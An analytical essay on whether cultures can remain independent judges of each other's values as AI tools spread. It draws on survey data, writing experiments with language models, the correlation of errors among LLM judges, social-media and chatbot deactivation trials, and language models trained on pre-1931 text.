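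Societies' values may become more alike, or their errors may come to share a cause. Either change could cause trouble, and either can happen without the other. Suppose people in countries A and B come to think that children should not work in mines. If people in each country reached that view by looking at what mining did to their own children, the two countries have become more alike but are still useful checks on each other. Now suppose A and B go on disagreeing about God, divorce and obedience, while the same company's AI companion persuades people in both that a friend who contradicts you is a bad friend. Their values differ almost as much as before, but B can no longer catch A's mistake about friendship.

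Cultures lose their independence as judges only when their errors share a cause. Growing similarity between cultures matters mainly because it may be a sign of such a cause, and because it leaves people with fewer ways of life to compare.

### National values have moved apart since 1981

The World Values Survey has asked samples of adults about family, religion, politics and morality since 1981. One analysis covers the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds up to 2022, using answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. The countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, whereas convergence would have brought them closer together.

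Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom. The variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the survey's latest round, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

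Getting richer did not make countries alike either. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, but faster in Canada, so the gap in acceptance grew by half.

Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike. Geographical closeness predicted similar values about twice as strongly in the last round as in the first, even after the researchers controlled for wealth and other differences. If A is a rich Western country, it can therefore draw on more foreign disagreement than it could forty years ago, but most of that disagreement comes from further away.

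Nearly all of these interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they cannot show how chatbots affect national values. They do cover the years when social media feeds spread, and the results for those years are less reassuring. Among 33 countries with data for three consecutive decades, values grew further apart from the 1990s to the 2000s, but no further apart in the 2010s. Feeds may have contributed to this. Some countries may also have had little room left to change, since a country where nearly everyone already accepts divorce cannot become much more accepting of it.

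The survey may also miss some Indigenous populations, who include many of the people least exposed to AI curation.

### Schooling and Hanson's world monoculture

National averages can move apart while one group in every country, perhaps university graduates, becomes more like its counterparts abroad. In *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026), Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna used the same survey to compare the answers of 268,992 people in 95 countries, interviewed between 2005 and 2022. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Better-educated people gave answers closer to those of English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

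LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that in 70% of the countries studied, more educated people were significantly closer culturally to the United States than less educated people. For example, Russians with a degree were much closer to Americans than Russians with little schooling, who were very distant. Education did not bring people closer to China, Russia or India.

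A researcher who recruits outsiders at a university in B, or through an online panel, will tend to find the people there whose values are closest to the West's. Muthukrishna warns that comparing students in Nairobi with students in Toronto may lead researchers to badly underestimate how different the two cultures are.

The study compares people with different amounts of schooling and does not follow anyone's values over time. Teenagers who already lean towards individualism may stay at school longer. White also stresses that highly educated people around the world still differ a great deal.

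The economist Robin Hanson makes the much bigger claim that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and that a single culture shared by the world's elites now dominates these. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post about a talk he gave in 2024, explains why this worries him. He thinks that cultures, like species, stay well adapted mainly because some outlast others. With few separate cultures left, and less war and famine to eliminate those that work badly, harmful changes can accumulate. He sees falling birth rates as a sign that this is happening. Kulveit and colleagues also think that the old check on harmful cultures is weakening, but they attribute this to machines, whereas the process Hanson describes began long before AI.

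In *World Value Drift*, Hanson calls the finding that values diverged "mildly good news", because the rest of the world has not followed the rich Western countries. He adds that the world's elites are probably much closer to the Western trend than national averages are, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. He also says there is still far too little diversity.

White and Muthukrishna's results only partly support Hanson's view. Educated people lean towards the West, as he would expect, but people with higher incomes or who rated their own status higher did not show the same pattern, which is a problem for a theory about elites. Hanson predicts that others will follow, but forty years of survey data from Asia and Africa do not yet support this.

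The post raises a different objection. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from the outside, yet everything he fears losing, such as innovation and liberalism, is something his own culture prizes. If the Amish eventually replaced his culture, selection between cultures would be working as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that this was what he meant. He argued that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall, and that an outside view would have helped them see the danger coming.

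His outside view is therefore a prediction about whether a culture will last. That is different from B's judgement of A, because a culture can last for centuries and still be bad for the people in it.

### Experiments with AI writing tools

AI could make cultures more alike faster than schools have, because people in many countries use the same few models. Most experiments so far concern writing.

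Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write without AI or with suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared as they typed.

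The model often suggested pizza, sushi and Christmas, though nobody had told it to sound American. On average, Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task and Americans accepted 19%. About half the text in the Indians' assisted essays came from the model. Indians' essays were more like the Americans' when they wrote with the model than when they wrote alone, and with its help they tended to describe their own food and festivals as a Westerner might. The model adapted when a writer had already supplied some Indian context, so people who began with a definite idea of their own had some protection from this influence.

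Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, tested whether the influence runs only one way. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss, each in their own language. Participants wrote the first email unaided. For the other two, they could edit AI drafts, one direct and the other full of apologies and polite hedges. The researchers counted these markers of indirectness per 100 words.

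Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of these markers. The direct draft reduced the Japanese writers' count by 3.7 markers per 100 words, while the indirect draft changed it by 0.2. The American writers' count changed by 4.9 with the indirect draft and by 0.5 with the direct one. So an AI system with either country's manners would change emails by writers from the other.

This result is partly to be expected, because the drafts made up more than 85% of the final emails on average, so the emails mostly took on the drafts' style. A draft that already resembles a person's own writing can't change it much. The researchers had also picked the pairs of drafts with the largest contrast they could find, and they analysed only people who had chosen to generate both drafts. This included nearly all the Japanese participants but fewer than two thirds of the Americans, several of whom said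 they preferred to write in their own words.

Two findings are evidence against rapid convergence. Japanese and American emails still differed clearly in 2026, after several years of widespread chatbot use. Three different models also all wrote more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than when prompted in English.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), uses a mathematical model to explore what might happen after years of such use. Each writer has a preferred style, and all of them use one AI system with a fixed style of its own. The writer's style gradually settles at a mixture of the two:

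final style = (1 − *c*) × preferred style + *c* × the AI's style

Here *c* is the pressure to conform, from 0 for none to 1 for complete imitation. Suppose one writer would prefer to apologise in 40% of emails and another in 10%, and the AI does so in 20%. If *c* is one half, the writers end up at 30% and 15%, which halves the gap between them. If *c* is 1, both apologise in 20% of emails.

In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, retraining the AI on what people write shifts the style they converge towards, but if everyone conforms equally, it does not change how different their styles end up. Giving each writer a personalised system can preserve differences. The researchers also find that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, because each benefits from sounding clear and fluent but ignores what others lose when a distinctive voice disappears. They tested the model only on simulated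 writers and say it covers style, not reasoning or perspective.

Personalisation might therefore protect variety but not independence. A companion could speak B's dialect, remember its festivals and respect its religion, even though its makers, like those of the version sold in A, had trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. A and B would look as different as ever in surveys, but both might be making the same mistake about their companions.

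### What a change in style shows about values

Agarwal and colleagues describe an imaginary user who means to name the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity, but accepts an AI tool's suggestion of Sylvester Stallone to save effort. The user presumably still prefers Shah Rukh Khan. To show that someone's values had changed, researchers would have to take the tool away and see what the person thought some weeks later.

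Neither of these experiments did that. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on ten basic values after the writing, and Indians and Americans differed on eight of them. But the questionnaire was meant to confirm that the two groups came from different cultures, not to test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values. In the experiment by Sakai and colleagues, participants wrote the unaided email first, so nobody knows whether the draft's manners carried over into the next email they wrote alone.

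Changes in meaning are a step closer to changes in values. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Among those who had it write much of the text, nearly 70% more essays took no side. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with.

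A further test by the same researchers avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's advice on each, and had models from three companies revise them. The students' own revisions had been small and had gone in various directions. The models changed the meaning more, and all three pushed the essays in the same direction, towards something unlike any of the human essays. They did this even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model's grammar correction changed this to America not being ready until people could introduce the cars efficiently enough to reap their advantages.

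A student who hands in that version may not have become more enthusiastic about self-driving cars. But people often discover what they think by writing it down, and Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model moved people's views towards the model's. However, the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues produced soon faded. A change in what people argue is therefore somewhat better evidence of a change in values than a change in style, which is only weak evidence.

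Chatbots may undermine the proposal to consult outsiders by changing what people write, even if nobody's values change. Suppose people in ten countries write down what they think of A, and most of them ask a chatbot to tidy the result. The chatbot might turn several angry answers and several admiring ones into the same balanced paragraph. A reader in A would then think the ten countries agreed when they did not. Researchers could easily prevent this by recording people's spoken answers before anybody edits them.

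Abdulhai and colleagues found signs of something similar among experts. An analysis classed 21% of the paper reviews at a major machine learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. These reviews gave less weight to clarity and to the significance of the research, and scored papers a point higher on average. Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper so that their mistakes partly cancel out, but this works less well when reviewers rely on the same kind of model.

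### Counting independent judges

Pollsters have long known that interviewing twenty people on one street tells them less than interviewing twenty people scattered across a city, because neighbours tend to be alike. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for how much less, and it applies to judges as well:

effective number of judges = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

*N* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. When *r* is 0, one judge's error tells you nothing about the others, and when *r* is 1, all the judges are always wrong together.

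The formula is based on how far the judges' average verdict is likely to be from the truth. Let *V* be the variance of one judge's error, a measure of its typical size. Averaging the verdicts of *n* independent judges reduces the variance to *V*/*n*, because their errors partly cancel. Correlated errors cancel less, so the average of *N* judges has a variance of *V*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number.

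| Societies consulted | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation *r* between societies' errors is a modest 0.1, 100 societies are equivalent to about nine independent judges. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to about two. Adding more societies hardly helps, because the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/*r* when *r* is positive. The formula also allows for judges who tend to err in opposite directions. If the errors of a very devout society and one very fond of gadgets have a correlation of −0.5, the two are equivalent to four independent judges.

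The formula assumes that all the judges are about equally reliable and that their verdicts count equally. It measures independence, not quality, so a hundred people tossing coins would count as a hundred judges. It also treats every pair of judges as about equally correlated. This does not affect the total for a plain average, but it hides which judges are independent of one another. Suppose there are ten regions of ten societies each, with a correlation of 0.5 between societies in the same region and none between regions. The hundred societies are then equivalent to about 18 independent judges. If only ten societies could be consulted, choosing one from each region would give the equivalent of ten independent judges, while choosing all ten from one region would give fewer than two.

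That is a reason to look for judges far away if values are converging within regions. It is only a rough guide, because cultures can have similar values without making the same errors.

Anthropologists ran into this problem in 1888. Edward Tylor had collected facts about marriage customs among some 350 peoples and was looking for customs that occurred together more often than they would by chance. For example, he expected that in nine peoples, by chance, husbands would both live with their wives' families and ceremonially avoid their in-laws. He found fourteen such peoples. After he presented the results in London, Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent. If several peoples had inherited or borrowed the same pair of customs from one source, Tylor had counted a single case several times.

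This is now called Galton's problem. Some researchers respond by choosing societies that are unlikely to be copies of one another. In 1969, George Murdock and Douglas White published a standard sample of 186 societies, selected from different cultural areas, which researchers still use. Others, including those who found that national values had diverged, keep all the cases and correct for how close together they are.

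Nobody has measured *r* for the judgements that societies make of one another. Researchers would need track records for many societies, of the kind suggested earlier for B, to check whether those societies had been wrong about the same changes. Counting how often the societies agreed would be misleading, because good judges agree whenever they are all correct.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

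In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *r* for nine AI models from seven companies acting as judges. Each model answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel voting together.

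Other panels have done slightly better or no better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that chose between pairs of answers, which made them worth 3.5 independent judges. Neither using models from different families nor changing the prompt style removed the shared errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models were worth about two judges for finding the most common human answer, and between 2.3 and 3.8 for estimating how human opinion was divided. The effective number of judges therefore depends on the task.

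With the panel of 32, the researchers could also make smaller panels more accurate and more independent by replacing one or two of the best models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Similarly, a society with a mediocre record might be worth consulting as an outsider if it has never made the same mistakes as the others.

These tests mostly concern logic and the quality of answers, so they provide little evidence of how models would judge a way of life. They are relevant if people in B form their opinion of A by asking a chatbot. If people in a hundred countries did so, they would adopt some of the models' shared mistakes, even if their chatbots came from different companies.

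### Why unanimous agreement can be weak evidence

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports were true. The readers who decided that the internet had ruined the Marubo made a similar mistake by treating repetitions of one account as independent confirmation.

A few invented figures show how little copying it takes to make unanimous agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose ten societies each have B's record from the earlier examples (rejecting 70% of losses and 40% of good changes), and the starting odds are again even. If their mistakes are unrelated and all ten reject A's change, the chance that it is a loss is 99.6%. Now suppose that on one question in ten they all take their verdict from a single source, which is no better than any one of them, and that they judge independently on the rest. A unanimous rejection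 then means only a 70% chance of a loss. Ten societies judging independently would all reject a real loss less than 3% of the time, so when all ten reject a change, they have probably used the same source.

A split verdict would be better evidence. If seven of the ten rejected the change and three approved it, they could not all have copied the same source, and the chance that the change was a loss would be 86%, the same as for the journalist's ten interviews.

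In this example *r* is only 0.1, and the formula treats the ten societies as about five independent ones. But if five independent societies all rejected the change, the chance of a loss would be 94%, not 70%. The formula describes the accuracy of an average verdict, so it can make a unanimous verdict look much stronger than it is. Kohli's models show the same effect on a smaller scale: when all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges who agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

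### Huemer's case for convergence as a sign of truth

People may also agree because they have all noticed the same fact. Chemists in Chile and Korea agree about the boiling point of ethanol, but this doesn't show that they have stopped judging independently.

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes an argument of this kind about morality in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Some sceptics say that genes and culture gave people their moral beliefs through processes unrelated to truth. Huemer replies that they cannot explain why values have become steadily more liberal over human history. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and that humanity is gradually discovering this. On his view, a world with less moral disagreement could be one in which more people are right.

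Agreement among societies is strong evidence for a belief only if they reached it at least partly on their own. Many did not. In the nineteenth century, Britain used its navy and its diplomats to press other countries to give up the slave trade. Muthukrishna says that school systems worldwide "still carry the fingerprints of their Western origins". Beliefs that spread this way may still be true, as knowledge of vaccination also spread from a few places. But when a hundred countries adopt a belief from one source, their agreement adds little to the evidence that source provided.

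Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there seems to have been a global shift towards liberal values, but argues that the historical evidence fits better with there being no moral truths independent of human minds. The survey data also complicate Huemer's argument, because since 1981 the surveyed countries have moved apart most on liberal values, which gained ground in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about level on average in Asia and Africa. Huemer is describing centuries, so forty years of data cannot refute him, and countries that change earlier would move away from the rest for a time even if all were heading towards the same values. But it is harder to call the trend pervasive when support for liberal values has lately changed little across much of the world's population.

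The same uncertainty would arise if B came to share A's view of companions. People in B may have tried them and found that they made life better, in which case B's agreement would be evidence for A's view. Or the companies that had shaped A's tastes may have begun to shape B's, in which case B would no longer be an independent critic. A survey of B would give the same result in both cases.

One way to tell the difference would be to look at places where the companions were made with other aims. Suppose a health service in B offered a companion designed to get lonely patients back in touch with their neighbours, and earned nothing from long conversations. If its users came to value AI company as highly as people in A do, it would be harder to attribute this to companies tuning their software to hold attention. The two companions might still share an underlying model, which would weaken the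 test.

### Lévi-Strauss and Geertz on keeping cultures apart

Keeping judges independent means limiting how much people influence one another, and Lévi-Strauss thought some limit was worth having. In 1971, UNESCO invited him to open its international year against racism, expecting him to repeat what he had written in *Race et Histoire* nearly twenty years before. Instead, he gave a lecture called "Race and Culture", which dismayed UNESCO's staff. The director-general unexpectedly spoke first to cut down his time, so Lévi-Strauss read the whole text at high speed. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz recounts the episode and responds to the lecture in his own lecture, *The Uses of Diversity* (1985).

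Lévi-Strauss argued that people loyal to one set of values will be partly insensitive to others. He did not think this gave them any right to oppress anyone, and he objected to calling it racism. He thought cultures might need this insensitivity to survive and renew themselves, because all true creation requires "a certain deafness to the appeal of other values". He said the great creative periods came when distant peoples could communicate enough to stimulate one another, but not so often or so quickly that their differences wore away.

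This resembles the earlier model of contact, in which a judge is most useful somewhere between total ignorance of A and immersion in it. But Lévi-Strauss was defending deafness for the sake of creativity, and it is a doubtful quality in a judge. Cultures deaf to one another could supply many independent judges, but these would be no more useful than the judge who dislikes novelty.

Geertz objects that people who shut out other ways of life lose the chance to change their minds, or even to learn what is peculiar about themselves. He separates understanding from agreement: "We must learn to grasp what we cannot embrace." He also thinks that picturing cultures as separate trains is out of date. By 1985 there were Turks in Germany and Vietnamese fishermen on the coast of the Gulf of Mexico, and the sharpest moral disagreements were increasingly between people in the same country. In his view,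 contact had mixed people's outlooks without making them converge.

If Geertz is right, A may not need to look abroad for people who see things differently, since some of them will live next door. But if neighbours from five countries all asked the same chatbot how to handle a quarrel, their judgments would be less independent than they seemed.

Living close together does not guarantee understanding. Geertz describes a government programme in the American Southwest that had too few kidney machines, so it admitted patients by how ill they were and when they had applied. One patient, a Native American man, refused to stop drinking or even cut down, although the treatment required a strict diet. The doctors, mostly young idealists from the Northeast, thought he was taking the place of someone who would benefit more. But they were unwilling to remove him, and for several years he came punctually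 to every appointment and kept drinking, until he died. As far as Geertz could tell, neither side learned much about the other or about itself.

The philosopher Richard Rorty, whom Geertz had also criticised, replied the following year in *On ethnocentrism* that the case had gone rather well. He argued that the doctors could treat their patient fairly without imagining what it was like to be him, because the rules required them to keep him on the machine. Rorty left it to anthropologists, novelists and journalists to make people like the patient visible to the rest of society, so that the rules would eventually include them.

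Rules of that kind could guarantee people in B a hearing in A, but they could not make anyone in A understand why a farmer would drive for hours to sit with a dying neighbour. For that, A would need some people who had learned how people in B see their own lives, and they would have to learn it while people in B still lived that way.

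## Ways to keep or replace outside judges

If AI companions spread through B as they did through A, people in A would soon have nobody to ask for an outside opinion. They could try to keep some communities less exposed. They could also consult people who give up AI for a while, old records, language models, or assemblies designed for the purpose. Any of these would need to be independent enough to catch A's mistakes and informed enough about A to judge it, and some would be burdensome for the people involved.

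### Paying communities to stay different

In *Pay Pariah Cults?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposes paying people to create and join cultures that differ from the dominant one. He starts with an analogy from genetics. If parents could choose their children's DNA, most would remove the same mutations and copy the same well-regarded genes. Each child might do better, but natural selection would have less variety to act on. He thinks cultures already have this problem, because each tends to do better by moving towards the world average.

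Under his scheme, a group would earn little for unusual food, clothes or music, and more for contrarian views on war, slavery, democracy, death or gender equality. The group would have to be able to sustain those views, for instance by being insular and suspicious of outsiders. Society would still discourage individuals who break its norms on their own.

Hanson wants the scheme to produce cultures that will last. Using it to recruit judges would have a serious flaw, because a community that earns its living by disagreeing with A has a reason to reject whatever A does. Its rejection would be little better as evidence than that of the judge who dislikes novelty. Insular and suspicious people would also know little about A. It would be better to pay a community to limit its use of feeds and chatbots, whatever it said about them. Even then, members might suspect that the money would stop if they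 reported that companions were harmless.

Hanson expects most people to reject the idea, because they regard their norms as established moral truths. In some cases they would be right to reject it. For example, a community paid to take a contrarian stance on slavery would presumably have to enslave people.

A community that only avoided chatbots would be far less objectionable, but A would still be using its members for its own purposes. Immanuel Kant held that nobody should treat other people merely as a means. Paying adults to live without chatbots, like paying them to work on an oil rig, need not break that rule if they understand the terms and can stop. The offer looks worse if A is rich and B is poor, because A would be paying people to go without something it keeps for itself.

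Children do not choose the way of life they are raised in. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had not heard what most of the children wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to "an open future", meaning that adults should not close off important choices before a child can make them. Children in A did not choose to grow up with companions either, so the objection applies to both ways of life, but it still counts against paying parents to narrow their children's options.

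A community serving as an outside judge might not have to give up much medical care, since a clinic could use AI to examine X-rays without making its patients any less useful as judges. Lost income would be harder to avoid. If employers and banks in the wider economy came to deal with people mainly through chatbots, the income of a community that refused to use them would fall further behind each year, and a fair payment to the community would have to grow.

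Members would also need a real chance to leave. A Hutterite colony, a Christian community that holds property in common, expelled some men after they joined another church. Canada's Supreme Court ruled against the men in 1970, and they got no share of the assets they had helped build. A payment scheme could avoid this by putting part of the money into personal accounts that members could take with them. Researchers would then have to interview people who left as well as those who stayed.

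Governments already protect the isolation of some peoples, but for those peoples' own sake. Brazil used to send expeditions to contact isolated groups in the Amazon. So many people died of disease afterwards that in 1987 it switched to protecting the groups' land and letting them decide whether to make contact. When members of one such group approached a village near the Peruvian border in 2014 and caught influenza, government health workers treated them. A government that wanted the group to stay isolated so that it could serve as an outside judge would have had a reason to regret the contact.

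The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill criticized this policy in *Science* in 2015, arguing that such small groups are unlikely to survive in the long run and that carefully planned contact would be safer. Survival International strongly disagreed. Both sides argued about what would be best for the isolated peoples, and neither suggested keeping them apart because they might be useful to others.

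A could follow the same principle by making life easier for people who already want to avoid AI curation. It could keep paper forms, staffed telephone lines and some schools without chatbots. This would preserve a few possible judges without asking anyone to give up something they want.

### Paying people to stop for a few weeks

Asking people in A to stop using a technology for a while burdens them much less. They also know A well, and economists have already run large experiments of this kind with social media.

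Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers took the 61% who wanted less than $102, paid a random selection of them to leave, and compared them with the rest of that group. Those who left spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and felt somewhat better.

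After four weeks off Facebook, the participants used it less than the comparison group and put a lower price on it. So part of their attachment seems to have depended on using it. By Mill's test, their new opinion deserves some respect, since they had recently lived both with and without it.

A much larger study before the 2020 election gave less striking results. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to leave for six weeks, and the rest $25 to leave for one. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly participation online. The effects on polarisation, on whether people thought the election legitimate, and on turnout were all close to zero. The drop in polarisation from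 2018 did not recur, although the second break was longer.

The volunteers were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only about one in 530 ended up in the main sample. The people most attached to Facebook, whose approval of it most needs checking, were probably the least likely to accept $150 to leave.

In 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran the first large trial of giving up AI assistants, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

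Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met more people face to face and worked about as much as before. Their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement and another 42% said little or nothing had changed.

About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks rather than companionship, and a fifth had never used it socially. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked the chatbot, such as how to cook a dish. Apparently, people who never wanted a chatbot as a friend can still lose small occasions for company by using one, and that loss would be easy to miss.

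The effect was small and self-reported. Two weeks after the trial, those who had given up AI for longer still reported less loneliness and much less AI use than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use. They may have told the researchers, or convinced themselves, that the break had the effects they thought it should. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, although the researchers adjusted for this.

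None of these experiments asked people whether their society had changed for the worse. Even if one had, the answers would have come from people whom that society had formed. Someone in A who has confided in an AI companion since the age of five will still expect a friend never to interrupt after spending June without the companion, just as a Portuguese speaker who uses only English for a month still speaks Portuguese. Zhao and colleagues found that the break reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, and suggest that AI may have become part of their routines. A two-week break can interrupt a routine, but there is no evidence that it restores the values someone would have had without AI.

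One person's break also doesn't change what everyone else does. The abstainer in A who goes out looking for company finds the same empty café. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students about TikTok to measure how much other people's use matters. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave the app for a month while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing a platform from many people at once could have effects that their experiment could not detect.

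Randomly choosing whole schools or small towns to stop using companions together would come closer to showing what life without them was like. It would cost more than paying individuals, and some residents would not want to take part. The study would also still last only months, while the change in A took twenty years.

### Judgements recorded before the change

A's earlier population was less exposed to AI than its present one, and its exposure can't increase, because what people wrote or told pollsters twenty years ago doesn't change when their grandchildren get AI companions.

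This makes old records better evidence than old people's memories. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that living witnesses can answer new questions, but that what they have learned since may have changed how they see the past. They describe research by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert on the "illusion of moral decline". People consistently say that others are less kind and honest than they used to be, yet when pollsters asked about current morality year after year, the answers stayed fairly stable. Someone in A who remembers a kinder society may have the same illusion, and a survey from that time could help show whether they do.

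Old opinions can be independent of AI curation and still be wrong. In 1936, about four in five Americans polled by Gallup did not approve of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Most Americans today would call the change in opinion since then a gain.

A community could also decide in advance what it would count as a loss. Its members might write that it would be a loss if most children came to confide in a machine rather than in anyone they knew, even if the children were happy. They could add what would change their minds, such as finding that those children still made friends easily. The date on the statement would prove that it was written before AI companions could shape it, and writing it would take an afternoon.

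People can still record their views of some changes before those changes have gone far. Kirk and colleagues found that few British adults use AI for company every day, so a British statement about AI companions written now would come early in the change, but one about social media feeds would come about fifteen years too late. In Malawi, where most adults have not heard of AI, people could still record their views of both companions and feeds.

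The writers cannot address what they did not foresee. A family in 1990 might have written that everyone should talk at dinner, without imagining an AI companion that joins in. The meaning of words like "friend" may also change. If people in A start counting companions as friends, a survey that repeats the old question about close friends could show no decline even if people have fewer human friends.

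Recording reasons as well as rules would help. If the family wrote that dinner matters because it teaches children to put up with people who disagree with them, a later reader could work out that an agreeable machine doesn't teach this. But that reader would live in A and might interpret the reasons to suit A, so people in B who still eat together would be a useful check on that interpretation.

It is also unclear how much authority the earlier people should have. Doctors face a similar question when someone signs instructions refusing treatment and then develops dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He argued that if she had asked not to be kept alive in that condition, doctors should honor the request, because she would have made it when she could still judge her life as a whole.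 The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should care about the interests of the patient in front of them.

People in A are not ill and can reason about the change, so the case for overruling them is much weaker. They can consider an old statement as evidence and respond to it without having to obey it.

### Language models trained only on old text

A language model trained only on old text might be as independent as a written record and also able to answer new questions. Several now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares English models whose training text ends at dates from 1875 to 1930, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on Classical Chinese. The Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, including offensive ones, as a model meant to preserve a past outlook should.

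Talkie, one of the largest language models trained on historical text, learned from English books, newspapers, patents and court cases published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that later facts still got into the training data, probably through documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. As a result, the model has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

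Present-day AI had a more direct influence when the developers taught talkie to hold a conversation. They first used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. Then they had one of Anthropic's Claude models score talkie's answers and trained talkie to get higher scores. Finally, they used practice conversations between talkie and another Claude model. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this influence inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version talked in numbered lists after this training.

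If the makers of A's AI companions had trained them to please users, and a similar AI had then helped train the 1930 model, that model might share the preferences it was supposed to check. Nobody has shown that talkie has this problem, but its old books alone no longer make it independent.

Using talkie can change people's minds. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. Participants guessed how their model would complete sentences on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job, and why. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good.

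At the start, the talkie group rated people of a century ago 0.80 points higher than people today. By the end that gap had disappeared, while the other group's gap had shrunk only from 0.61 to 0.54. Participants had lowered their opinion of the past without raising their opinion of the present.

The researchers describe this as weakening the illusion of moral decline. It is less clear whether participants' view of 1930 became more accurate, because hardly any opinion polls existed then to compare it with. The two models differed in skill and style as well as date. Yakura and colleagues say that a conversation with such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. Someone in A who came away thinking less of the past might have learned something about it, or might only have been reacting to the model's clumsiness and old-fashioned opinions.

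*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the past, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. One test compared the probability each model assigned to the real historical answer with the probabilities it assigned to false or anachronistic ones, and talkie did best. In the other test, the models wrote their own answers, and the researchers scored how well these fitted a particular setting, such as an American fashion column of the 1870s. On the hardest writing tasks, genuine passages averaged 90 points, while the best current commercial model got 72 and the conversational version of talkie got 33.

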